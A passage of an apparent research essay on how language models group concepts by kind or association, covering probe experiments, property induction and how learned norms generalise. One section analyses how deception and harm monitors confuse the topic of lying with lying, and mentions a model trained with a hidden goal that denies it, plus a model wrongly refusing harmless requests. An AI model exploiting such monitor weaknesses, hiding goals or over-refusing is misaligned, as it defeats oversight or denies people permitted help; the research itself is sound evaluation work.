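| Question about a broad group itself | 51% | 43% | 50% |

Grouping by kind extended to animals outside the SAEs' training, though far from perfectly. For example, the SAEs were trained on honeybees but not beetles, yet questions about beetles still tended to activate the "insect" feature. Questions that named a broad group directly did no better than chance.

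Guo and colleagues also changed the features and recorded the model's answers, which tests whether the model uses the information that can be decoded from them. For instance, replacing the "cow" feature with the "eagle" feature should make the model answer that a cow's body is covered in feathers. Swaps between animals succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary SAE, and swaps between classes succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 26%. The gain was much larger in a second taxonomy, of facts about people's lives, where swaps at the middle level succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 16% for the best alternative. Turning a feature off was more precise, reducing accuracy on questions about that concept to 2% or less while accuracy on other concepts stayed at 91% or above.

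TaxoSAE is good evidence that a model's representations can support a taxonomy, but weak evidence that they fit a taxonomy better than other groupings. A fair comparison would give the same three SAEs a thematic grouping, with cow, milk and barn under "farm", and test whether they could place "tractor" correctly. If that worked equally well, the method would be recovering whatever grouping researchers chose.

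### A story about lying and a lie

Developers also train probes to watch for dangerous behaviour. A deception monitor reads a model's representations as the model writes and flags output that looks like a lie. It could confuse lying with things associated with lying, which is like confusing a dog with its leash. A story about a con man, a history of propaganda and a translation of someone else's lie all involve deception, but a model that writes them is not lying. A monitor trained on lies and ordinary text could learn to detect the topic of deception instead of lying and still score well.

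In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained harm probes, which are classifiers on model representations, to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same requests to change their structure, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

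This shows that the probes relied on wording, but not that they relied on topic, because bread has nothing to do with weapons. Another of Wang and colleagues' tests comes closer to showing reliance on topic. On safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running computer program), the false alarm rate was 40% to 80%. When asked directly whether the original requests were harmful, the models themselves were right at least 96% of the time. The probes' errors probably came from their training data, in which harmful and harmless requests differed in subject and phrasing as well as in harm, so a probe could succeed by using any of the three.

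A low false alarm rate on general text does not show that a detector responds to harmful requests rather than to topics associated with harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average, but the seven test sets were general ones, including mathematics problems and programming tasks. A detector that responded to any mention of weapons would also pass that test. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a probe with a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms on plainly worded harmless prompts flagged 35% of harmless prompts with less usual wording. The models refused only 4.5% of those prompts, so the wording affected the probe more than the models.

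Some detectors raise fewer false alarms. *SITO* (2026) audited a commercial text filter on deliberately difficult examples. The filter flagged 1.3% of the harmless English ones and none of the educational texts. Because the filter reads text rather than representations, the result is weak evidence about probes, but it shows that high false alarm rates on difficult harmless text are avoidable.

### Deception probes and their confounds

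For deception, one of the most direct tests comes from *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models. It applied existing deception probes while a model recited a deceptive line as an actor, translated one, or gave wrong answers as part of an open game. The probes often had high false alarm rates, which suggests that they were responding to deceptive-sounding content or to the task's framing.

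Other probes may respond to the instruction the model was given. Researchers often make training data by telling a model to be honest in half the examples and to lie in the other half. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that probes built from pairs of instructions detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. A control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this conclusion doubtful. The replies inserted for the control stated no answer, so there was nothing to lie about, but probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received. A probe that detects the instruction will appear to detect intent as long as the model does what it is told.

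von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated several of these possibilities. They asked three language models factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They measured each probe by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and a score below that means the probe tends to get them the wrong way round.

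Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with a role, so a probe could score well just by detecting the role. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same flat-earther prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, though a third's barely changed (0.91 to 0.90).

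Another test set truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The two possible replies were "(13)", which is true but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is false but follows the format. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the false reply as more truthful. The exception scored 0.96, but in other tests it had ranked false answers above true ones.

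Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on examples in which obedience and truth sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. It scored 1.00 on the arithmetic test, as expected from its training, and 0.98 on the role-play answers, which were quite different from its training examples. This suggests that better-chosen examples can fix much of the problem, though there are probably other confounds. On a newer model, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on the arithmetic test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on role-play answers under a shared prompt.

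These evaluations disagree about what counts as lying. *Position* counts it as a false alarm when a probe flags a model that says false things while playing a medieval peasant. Von Klinski and colleagues have a model play a medieval physician and count it as a miss when the probe doesn't flag the falsehoods. Both choices are defensible, since the user may be misled whether or not the model is "really" lying, but no probe can satisfy both. Developers have to decide which behavior they want to detect before they can measure whether a probe detects it.

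*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines lying narrowly, as the model stating something it believes is false. The training data contains 163,016 transcripts, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the earlier answer and the reply to this question can be honest or dishonest. When a model admits that it lied earlier, its reply is an example of talking about a lie without telling one.

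Their clearest test used two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other's denial was true. The transcripts had the same structure and no visible reasoning, so there was almost nothing in the text to tell them apart. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

A probe that detected only the topic could not have done this. The two models differed in their training, so the probe might have picked up on some other difference between them. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that their probes could distinguish a model's real hidden goal from other goals, which makes that less likely. The probe may still be responding to a goal the model recognises as its own, rather than to the lie. One could check this by having the model admit to the goal, which would be just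 as familiar but would involve no lie.

Even a probe with a very high AUROC can miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims in records of AI agents at work, and it had an AUROC of 0.98. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 19%. Turns in which an agent honestly discusses a falsified record could well produce more false alarms than neutral turns.

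### Crossing topic with act

A control set can separate the topic from the act in the same way that crossed word pairs separate thematic from taxonomic relations. For deception, the four cells could look like this:

| | The model lies | The model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| About deception | Says the con man in a story was honest, though the story shows that he lied | Says correctly that the con man lied |
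| About something else | Says a software test passed, after seeing it fail | Says correctly that the test failed |

Existing research offers parts of this design. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has people label harmful intent and practical guidance separately, so a threat with no method and a method with no threat fall into different categories. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) compares 72 texts that use a slur with 72 that condemn it, and hides the slur so that classifiers can't rely on it. The best classifier flagged none of the condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 uses.

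Suppose two deception probes flag these shares of each cell (the numbers are invented):

| | Lies about deception | Truths about deception | Lies about other things | Truths about other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Probe B | 90% | 10% | 85% | 5% |

On a test that compared only lies about deception with ordinary truthful text, both probes would catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 5% of the truthful text. The full set shows that Probe A responds mainly to the topic of deception, which raises the share of texts it flags by 80 percentage points, while lying raises it by 5. For Probe B, lying raises the share by 80 points and the topic by 5.

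A result like Probe B's, with one threshold for all four cells, would therefore be evidence that a detector tracks the act. The false alarm rate should be nearly as low for honest text about deception as for other honest text, and the detector should catch lies nearly as often on topics absent from its training data as on topics in it. The honest text should include fiction, quotation, translation and criticism, since a probe might work on one and fail on another. Each lie should also be paired with a truthful answer that has the same instructions and similar wording, and in some pairs the lie should be the answer that disobeys the instructions.

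The researcher has to check that the model can give the true answer in each case, for example by asking the same question without an incentive to lie. Otherwise some of the "lies" will be mistakes. The set also has to be fairly large. The audit of the commercial filter had between 115 and 118 harmless English examples in each category, and even where the filter flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3.2%. At that rate, if only one text in a hundred is harmful, four out of five flags would be false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 honest texts about deception with no false alarms.

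## How a newly learned fact spreads in a language model

Probes and sparse features can show that a model groups dogs with wolves, but not what effect the grouping has. One way to find out is to teach the model a new fact about dogs and see what else the model applies it to. Psychologists have long used this test, called property induction, with people.

Someone who learns that robins have sesamoid bones will probably expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. Experimenters choose properties that people know little about, so that the answers depend on how the animals are related. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, proposed that the inference from robins to sparrows is stronger the more similar the two are. It is also stronger the more similar robins are to the other members of the smallest category that contains both, which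 here is birds. With one starting fact, this gives

strength = α × sim(robin, sparrow) + (1 − α) × average sim(robin, bird)

where α sets how much each part counts. Suppose α is 0.5, robins have a similarity of 0.9 to sparrows, and their average similarity to birds is 0.6. The strength is then 0.75. For whales, the smallest shared category is animals. If the two similarities are 0.1 and 0.3, the strength is only 0.2.

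The formula takes the similarities as given and doesn't specify what they depend on. This matters because some people count thematic relations as part of similarity, as Simmons and Estes found. If the formula used such a person's ratings, it could wrongly predict that, after learning that dogs have a certain bone, she would infer that leashes have it too.

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared GPT-4 with 120 people on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-4 reproduced most of the human patterns, including the preference for arguments about similar animals. But people often find an argument weaker when it includes a fact about a different kind of thing, and GPT-4 did not reproduce this pattern. For example, the inference from flies to bees seems stronger than the inference from flies and orangutans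 to bees, but GPT-4 chose the second as stronger.

*Inductive reasoning in minds and machines* (2024) reports a less favourable result for language models. Leading models did not match human induction by themselves, but their representations did when combined with psychologists' theories. A model may therefore represent the similarities that matter for human induction without using them as people do. Neither result shows much about thematic relations, and Han and colleagues mostly tested arguments within one category, such as birds.

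### Separating kind from resemblance

Things of the same kind usually resemble each other, so a model that extends a property from birds to robins could be relying on either kind or resemblance. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", where "daxable" is a made-up word. They tested Llama 3, Mistral and two versions of Gemma 2, which range from 2 to 9 billion parameters.

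The questions used 4,032 pairs of a category and an object, drawn from 44 categories and 1,281 objects. In half of the pairs, the object belonged to the category. The rest were split evenly between objects very similar to the category and objects very different from it. Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, one based on the contexts in which words occur and the other on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the second measure, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that used only similarity would therefore extend a new property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins, while a model that used only category membership would extend it to all birds equally and never to bees.

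The models gave the taxonomically correct answer for 79% to 90% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They usually leaned towards "yes" for members of the category, even dissimilar ones, and towards "no" for non-members. The main exception was Llama, which on average leaned towards "yes" for non-members that were similar to the category, judging by people's choices. Membership mostly determined the answer, but among both members and non-members, "yes" was more likely when the object was more similar to the category.

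Rodriguez and colleagues also report correlations between similarity and the probability of "yes", which were 0.59 to 0.68 for the similarity measure based on people's choices and 0.26 to 0.42 for the one based on word contexts. These correlations probably overstate the role of similarity. Members of a category tend to be more similar to it than non-members are, so even a model that used only taxonomic kind would show some correlation. Comparing similar and dissimilar objects among members and non-members separately avoids most of this problem.

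Simple word association is unlikely to explain the answers. When the question was about a different property from the one learned, such as whether robins "have feps" when birds were daxable, the models answered "no" 83% to 98% of the time, even though the two nouns were as strongly associated as before.

The experiment had no separate set of thematic pairs. However, the measure based on word contexts rated a headlight (0.82) above a sled (0.70) in similarity to vehicles, although a headlight is a part of a vehicle, not a kind of vehicle. So the similar non-members included at least some objects related to the category in other ways, and on average the models did not extend the property to the similar non-members. It would be worth testing many such pairs separately.

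### Swapping part of a representation

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the models use information about kind that researchers can find in their representations. If part of a representation holds the judgement that a robin is a kind of bird, copying that part into another question should carry the judgement with it. The procedure works like this:

1. Take two questions that differ only in their nouns, such as one about birds and robins (yes) and one about birds and orchids (no).
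2. Run the model on both and record its representations at the same layer and the same place in the sentence.
3. Replace part of the representation from the orchid question with the matching part from the robin question, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the model finish answering the orchid question. If the replaced part held the judgement about kind, the answer should change to "yes".

It is hard to know which part of a representation to replace, because a model may spread one piece of information over many numbers. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the model answers "yes" when their sum is more than 8. The orchid question gives (1, 2) and the robin question gives (5, 4). Copying only the robin's first number into the orchid's representation gives (5, 2), and copying only the second gives (1, 4), so the answer stays "no" both times. If we instead replace the orchid's sum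 of 3 with the robin's sum of 9, and keep the difference between the orchid's two numbers, we get (4, 5) and the answer changes to "yes".

Describing the two numbers by their sum and difference amounts to rotating the axes. Rodriguez and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns this kind of rotation for the model's much longer vectors. They trained it on 3,000 questions and tested it on the rest.

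Swaps at the second noun ("robins" or "orchids") worked well in the early and middle layers, while swaps at the first noun ("birds") had little effect. At the best place in each model, the answer after the swap matched the prediction 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 50% if the swaps had done nothing. As a check, Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to learn swaps that would make the models favour the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". These worked less well, so the method can't force just any answer.

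They then tried the successful swaps on only the hard pairs, in which the item was either a member with low similarity to the category or a non-member with high similarity to it. The table shows how often the swaps gave the predicted answer.

| Model | Word contexts: all pairs | Word contexts: hard pairs | People's choices: all pairs | People's choices: hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 81% | 80% | 63% |
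| Mistral 7B | 88% | 85% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 82% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 67% |

If the swapped part held only information about kind, the swap should have worked as well on the hard pairs as on the others. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle kind with similarity. Some of the drop may come from the models' mistakes, since a swap that copied a model's misclassification of bees as birds would count as a failure. But such mistakes would also suggest that similarity affects how the models judge kind. The models could still have cleaner information about kind elsewhere that they do not use for these questions.

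Rodriguez and colleagues also swapped the two nouns in taxonomic pairs. Every robin is a bird, but not every bird is a robin, so it is safer to extend a property from birds to robins than from robins to birds. After the swap, the models changed from "yes" to "no" in only 24% to 49% of cases. The unchanged "yes" answers are not clear errors, since it is reasonable to guess that birds share a property of robins, but they suggest that the models often respond to two things being related by kind without much regard to which is more general. Changing the wording of the prompt raised the smallest model's figure from 24% to 55%.

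### Teaching models an invented taxonomy

The models in that experiment had read about birds and robins many times in training, so the experiment can't show what in their training led them to extend properties by kind. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by inventing the things as well as the properties.

Eight invented entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", form a three-level tree. The tree splits them into two groups of four, and each group into two pairs. All eight share two properties, each group shares two more, and each pair shares another two. Partners in a pair have six properties in common, entities from different pairs in the same group have four, and entities from different groups have two.

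Sobotka and colleagues took partly trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion, and continued training them on ordinary text. For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch contained invented facts, which made up about 2% to 4% of the text. The facts appeared in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", with 30 different wordings that never named a category.

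One entity also had a new property that the text never mentioned for its partner. This partner was the target. Each of the six entities outside the pair had a control property of its own, which the text never mentioned for the target either. If facts spread within categories, the model should find it more likely that the target has its partner's new property, P, than one of the control properties, Cᵢ. Sobotka and colleagues call the difference the induction advantage:

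induction advantage = log p(P | target) − average of log p(Cᵢ | target)

They averaged this advantage over 12 sentence wordings, 10 of which had not appeared in training. If the model gives P a probability of 0.02 and each control property 0.005, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. An advantage of zero means the fact has spread no further within the category than outside it.

In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the new property spread to the target more than the control properties did, though the models still gave higher probabilities to facts they had seen. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the new property no longer spread more than the controls. This result is their strongest evidence, because the text still contained the new facts and lacked only the information about which entities belong together.

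The models can't have learned the pairs from partners' names appearing together. The four-year-olds in Matlen and colleagues' experiment had heard "dolphin" and "whale" together, but in the models' training text each sentence named only one entity. Each passage about the properties shared at one level covered all eight entities in random order, so partners appeared near each other no more often than other entities did. Partners were distinguished by appearing with the same properties, which is second-order similarity.

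Sobotka and colleagues also looked for the tree in the models' representations. They matched the entities into the most similar pairs, then matched those pairs with each other. This recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. The method always produces a balanced tree, so the shape itself is little evidence, but eight entities can be placed in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. The tree did not appear in the same models before they were given the invented facts.

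The tree is therefore decodable, but Sobotka and colleagues did not test whether the models' predictions depend on it. Rodriguez and colleagues' swapping method could test this.

### Size, forgetting and a second taxonomy

Larger models had a smaller induction advantage when trained on the same invented facts. The advantage was greatest in the smallest Pythia model, and greater in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, while a small one has to learn more efficiently by picking up what the members of a category share. In support, they found that larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps.

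Another possibility is that the larger models were predicting the text more accurately. Over thousands of batches, the target appeared repeatedly with its own six properties and never with its partner's new property. A careful reader could reasonably conclude that the target doesn't have the new property. Researchers could separate the two explanations by mentioning the target less often, so that the property's absence from the text would be weaker evidence that the target lacks it.

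In either case, the result does not imply that today's largest models generalise poorly, because Sobotka and colleagues held the amount of training data fixed, while developers usually increase it along with model size. By contrast, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested older models on familiar things and found that size had almost no effect on how typicality influenced their inductions.

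More ordinary training beforehand usually increased the advantage, so experience with language seems to help a model generalise from new facts. But once the invented facts stopped appearing in training, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps.

Sobotka and colleagues also taught some models a second taxonomy that put the same names into different categories. These models gradually forgot the first taxonomy, but they learned the second less well than models that had never learned the first. A taxonomy that a model no longer uses to make predictions can therefore still interfere with learning a new one.

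### When the prompt disagrees with the training

A user can also give a model new facts in the prompt. To study this, Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on only the entities' shared properties, then put the new properties in the prompt. The models extended the new properties to other entities in the same learned category, so what they had learned in training affected how they used facts from the prompt.

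In another test, the prompt listed properties that grouped the entities differently from the training text. The more times the prompt repeated this list, the more the models extended a new property according to the prompt's grouping, until that grouping outweighed the learned one. This change lasts only while the list is in the prompt, whereas the models learned the second taxonomy through further training.

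The invented category tree in these experiments was small, perfectly regular and present in every batch, whereas real categories overlap and have exceptions. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier tree to weaken the effect but not reverse it. They repeated the main experiment with much larger batches, which cut the invented facts to about 0.1% of the text. Pythia 160M learned more slowly, but the new property still spread more within the category than outside it.

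A more important limit for comparing taxonomic with thematic relations is that the entities had no other connections, such as taking part in events together, so there was only one grouping along which a new property could spread. That grouping is taxonomic only in the sense that its members share properties, and a property such as "gruffles deakly" could describe a body, a habit or a job.

### Whether models change relation with the property

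People who learn that an animal has a certain organ expect other animals of the same kind to have it, but they may expect a disease to spread to animals that come into contact with each other, as the fishermen did. Testing language models with made-up properties such as "daxable" can't show whether they do the same, because nothing about the word links it to kind more than to contact.

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a few more informative examples. One came from an experiment by Heit and Rubinstein, in which people's inferences depended on whether a property was about anatomy or behaviour. When the property was a feature of the liver, GPT-4 rated hawks as more likely to share it with chickens than with tigers, as people do. It also chose chickens when the property was gathering large amounts of food at once, although people give more weight to the fact that hawks and tigers both hunt.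 In all four examples where the property should have overridden general similarity, GPT-4 answered according to similarity.

But GPT-4 sometimes chose by thematic relation rather than by kind. When the property was just called "property P", GPT-4 answered that monkeys were more likely to share it with bananas than with mice, because monkeys eat bananas. People tend to make the same choice. GPT-4 could evidently use a thematic relation in an induction, even though it failed to adjust its choices to the property in the other examples.

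This evidence is thin because Han and colleagues recorded one answer to each example, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The hawks and tigers example also doesn't test a switch from taxonomic to thematic relations, because both animals play the same role in a hunt rather than complementary ones. A better test would be to tell a model that bears have either a new bone or a new parasite, and ask whether moose or salmon are more likely to have it too. No published study seems to have done this systematically.

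Current models would probably do well on the question about bears, since they can reason the answer out in words. That would show that they can use the thematic relation, but not which way a fact spreads when a model learns it in training and nobody asks it to reason.

### An experiment with two groupings

To find out, researchers could extend Sobotka and colleagues' method to entities that share properties along one grouping and events along another. No published study appears to have done this either. Eight invented entities would be enough for a simple version:

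| | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | bim, wug | nolt, tave |
| Kind 2 | zup, korl | modi, fisk |

As before, the training text would give all members of a kind the same properties, in separate sentences. Other sentences would describe the events, for example "the bim hauls the zup". Each participant should have a different role in its event, and no role should be common to a whole kind. Otherwise, the role would become another shared property of the kind, and the two groupings would no longer be separate. The text should also contain as many sentences about events as about properties, or the model might favour one grouping only because the text covered it more.

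The researchers would then teach the model a different new property for every entity except the bim, and measure how likely the model thinks it is that the bim has each one. The results might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| The new property belongs to | Relation to the bim | Probability for the bim | Advantage over unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wug | Same kind and same event | 0.040 | 2.08 |
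| Nolt or tave | Same kind only | 0.020 | 1.39 |
| Zup or korl | Same event only | 0.010 | 0.69 |
| Modi or fisk | Neither | 0.005 | 0 |

The last column is the difference in log-probability, as in the induction advantage. In this example, facts spread along both relations, but more by shared kind than by thematic association. The two effects are also additive, since 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08. Repeating the experiment with the names and new properties reassigned would show whether some words are just easier to predict than others.

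New properties could spread from the zup to the bim simply because the words "zup" and "bim" appear in the same sentences. To test this, a second group of models should be trained on text that mentions the same names together equally often but describes no event, such as lists. If the properties spread just as much in these models, the events are not responsible.

Another useful experiment would vary how much of the text describes events. If the event effect grew steadily with the number of sentences about events, developers could try to use the text in which a fact appears to predict how it will spread. If facts still spread by kind when most of the text was about events, the cause would more likely be how language models learn.

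A last version would test whether the type of property can determine which relation the model uses to generalize. The simplest way is to use words the model already knows, so that the zup either "has an organ called omat" or "has caught a disease called omat". If models behave like people, they should extend the organ mainly to other members of the zup's kind, and the disease more to the bim and the wug, which meet the zup in the same event. Researchers could then use the swapping method to test whether one part of the representation carries both inferences, or whether they can change the prediction about the disease without affecting the one about the organ.

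## What norms range over, and the argument that the relation matters for safety

A norm is a rule about what someone should or should not do, and it covers a range of cases. Developers often teach a language model a norm by training it on examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then has to extend the norm to requests it has never seen, much as it extends a new property from birds to robins. The argument that thematic and taxonomic relations matter for safety is about this step, and it has four premises:

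1. A model's representations can give thematic association more weight than kind, or the reverse.
2. What a model learns about one case spreads along whichever relation has more weight.
3. The cases a norm should cover differ from the cases associated with its examples.
4. Models learn at least some of their norms from examples.

If these are all true, and a model gives more weight to association than to kind, then a norm it learns from examples will apply to harmless things associated with those examples and miss unfamiliar cases that the norm should cover.

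Suppose developers use requests about arsenic, cyanide and other well-known poisons to train a model to refuse to help anyone poison another person. A toxicology student then asks how cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and a novelist asks for help with a scene in which a butler poisons a duke. Both requests resemble text about poisoning, but neither person is trying to poison anyone. Someone else asks for a recipe that would hide peanuts from a housemate with a severe allergy to them. Writing about poisoners seldom mentions peanuts, but the rule should cover this request as clearly as one about arsenic. A model that had learned the rule by association might refuse the student and the novelist and supply the recipe.

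The models tested encode both relations but give them different weights. It is less certain that learning spreads along the one with more weight. Small models extended invented facts within a learned category, but they had only one grouping to follow. People also use different relations for different properties, as the fishermen did for diseases, so a norm need not spread the way a fact about bones does. The premise about what norms cover also needs checking, because norms differ a lot in their scope.

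### Norms about roles

Extending the rule by kind would not solve the problem in the poison example. Cyanide is the same kind of substance in an exam question as in a murder, so the rule would cover both. It would also miss peanuts, which are a food, even though they play the same part in the plan as arsenic by making the victim ill.

Gentner and Kurtz (2004) describe categories of this sort in *Relational Categories*. Members of what they call an entity category, such as tulips or camels, share many properties of their own, while members of a relational category share a relation to other things. A bridge has to connect two things, but these can be river banks, generations or ideas, so two bridges may look nothing alike.

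Some relational categories are whole situations, which Gentner and Kurtz call schemas, and others are roles within a schema. Robbery is a schema with roles for a thief, goods and a victim, and poisoning is one with roles for a poisoner, something harmful and a victim. Markman and Stilwell proposed a similar division in 2001 and called categories such as "thief" role-governed. They distinguished these from feature-based categories such as "camel", categories of whole relations such as "playing", and transformational categories such as "team", which lets people treat a group as a single individual.

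Sharing a role is different from being thematically related. Two thieves who have never met share a role, whereas a thief and her victim are thematically related. A ticket, popcorn and a date all belong to a trip to the cinema, but Gentner and Kurtz point out that each has a different role there. Tickets for a film, a concert and a bus all have the same role, because each shows that the holder may enter.

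Many norms depend on roles or schemas. A kitchen knife becomes a weapon when someone threatens a neighbour with it, so a list of objects can't define "weapon". Whether walking across a field is trespass depends on whether the owner has forbidden it or invited the walker, not on what she looks like or how she walks. Relational words are also common, making up about half of the 100 most frequent nouns in a large collection of British English, according to informal ratings that Gentner and Kurtz describe.

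Relational categories seem harder to use than entity categories. In *Kinds of Kinds*, Kurtz and Gentner (2001) gave people four minutes to list members of a category. People listed an average of 23.2 members for entity categories such as fruit, but 14.2 for relational ones such as weapon, trap and barrier. They also agreed less about which members to list for relational categories. When other people were shown the most commonly listed members and asked what these had in common, they were much less likely to identify a relational category than an entity one.

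That last result bears directly on norms, because a model trained on examples also has to work out what the examples have in common. However, people did reach some very remote members of a category when they had its name to guide them. For "barrier", they began with walls and fences and went on to poverty and lack of education. This suggests that naming the role helps people find members that don't resemble the usual ones.

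Typical examples may also be a poor guide to a role. *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* notes that typicality depends on different things in role-governed and feature-based categories. Gentner and Kurtz count Barsalou's goal-based categories as role categories, so the best examples of a role, like those of a goal-based category, may be the ones closest to an ideal. A typical poison is therefore probably an unusually deadly one, like cyanide. Developers who train a model on the first examples that come to mind may leave out most of the ordinary things that can do the same harm.

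Young children often miss that a word names a role, even when an adult explains the role. Gentner and Kurtz describe an experiment by Hall and Waxman in which three-and-a-half-year-olds heard that a doll was a "blicket" because it was riding in a car. The children tended to extend the word to a similar-looking doll, not to a different doll in a vehicle.

Gentner and Klibanoff made the role easier to notice by showing it twice. Children aged three, four and six saw a knife with a watermelon and an axe with a tree. Some heard that the knife was "the blick" for the watermelon and the axe was the blick for the tree. They then had to pick the blick for a piece of paper from scissors (same role), a pencil (thematically related) and another piece of paper (same kind). Other children didn't hear the new word and had to pick what went with the paper "in the same way". Three-year-olds chose at random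 in both versions. The older children chose the scissors more often than chance, and did so more often with the new word than without it.

### Norms that belong to settings

Thematic association gives roughly the right range for some norms. The norm of being quiet in a library applies to conversation, ringtones and noisy snacks, which have little in common except that they can disturb readers. A child whose father hushes her for talking in the library would be right to silence her phone too, but she wouldn't need to keep whispering on the way home.

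In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) proposed that people store such norms as associations between a place and a way of behaving. In their first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform. Everyone who saw the platform expected to go there afterwards, but only some of those who saw the library did. The students then decided whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in an average of 524 milliseconds. Those who had only looked at the library picture averaged 568 milliseconds, and those who had seen the platform averaged 578.

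In the second experiment, 69 students saw the same pictures and then read words aloud into a microphone. Those who expected to visit the library averaged 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.6 for those who had only studied the picture and 84.5 for the railway group. A third experiment tested the table manners of 42 students. Expecting to visit an exclusive restaurant made students tidier while they ate a crumbly biscuit, but the effect depended on how strongly they had associated the restaurant with good manners a month earlier.

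These experiments are small, and the main results of the first two were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 in both). Other researchers have since failed to replicate the results of several well-known experiments in which a picture or a word seemed to change people's behaviour. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) also found that the library norm came to mind only when people's tendency to conform was active.

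If the results are right, even a norm that belongs to a setting doesn't spread to everything associated with that setting. The students who studied the picture thought about a library as much as the others did, but they didn't plan to enter one, and they read at normal volume. The novelist's request similarly brings poisoning to mind, but nobody in the conversation is planning to poison anyone. A model would therefore need to distinguish a setting it is in from one that someone is describing, whether the norm covers a role or a place.

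### How people infer a rule's scope from examples

People who learn a rule from examples are rarely told how far it extends, so they have to work it out. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues studied this with made-up rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants in some of the experiments saw violations in which someone's action caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes, but not to cases in which someone merely failed to prevent an outcome.

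Nichols and colleagues explain this with the size principle, which also helps to explain how children learn words. If a rule covers a certain number of possible violations, and each example is a random draw from them, the probability of seeing n particular examples is

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size of rule)ⁿ

Suppose a rule against causing harm covers half as many cases as a rule against causing or allowing it. An example of someone causing harm fits both rules, but is twice as probable under the narrower one. Four such examples therefore support the narrower rule 16 times as strongly as the broader one, and ten support it 1,024 times as strongly. If the broader rule were correct, we would expect some of the examples to show someone merely allowing harm.

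Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that people needed only one example to conclude that a rule was about acts. In this case, one example gives the narrower, act-based rule only a two-to-one advantage, so people probably expected a rule about acts before they saw the example. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the rules they come across, most of which are about acts. If so, how someone extends a new norm depends partly on the other norms she knows.

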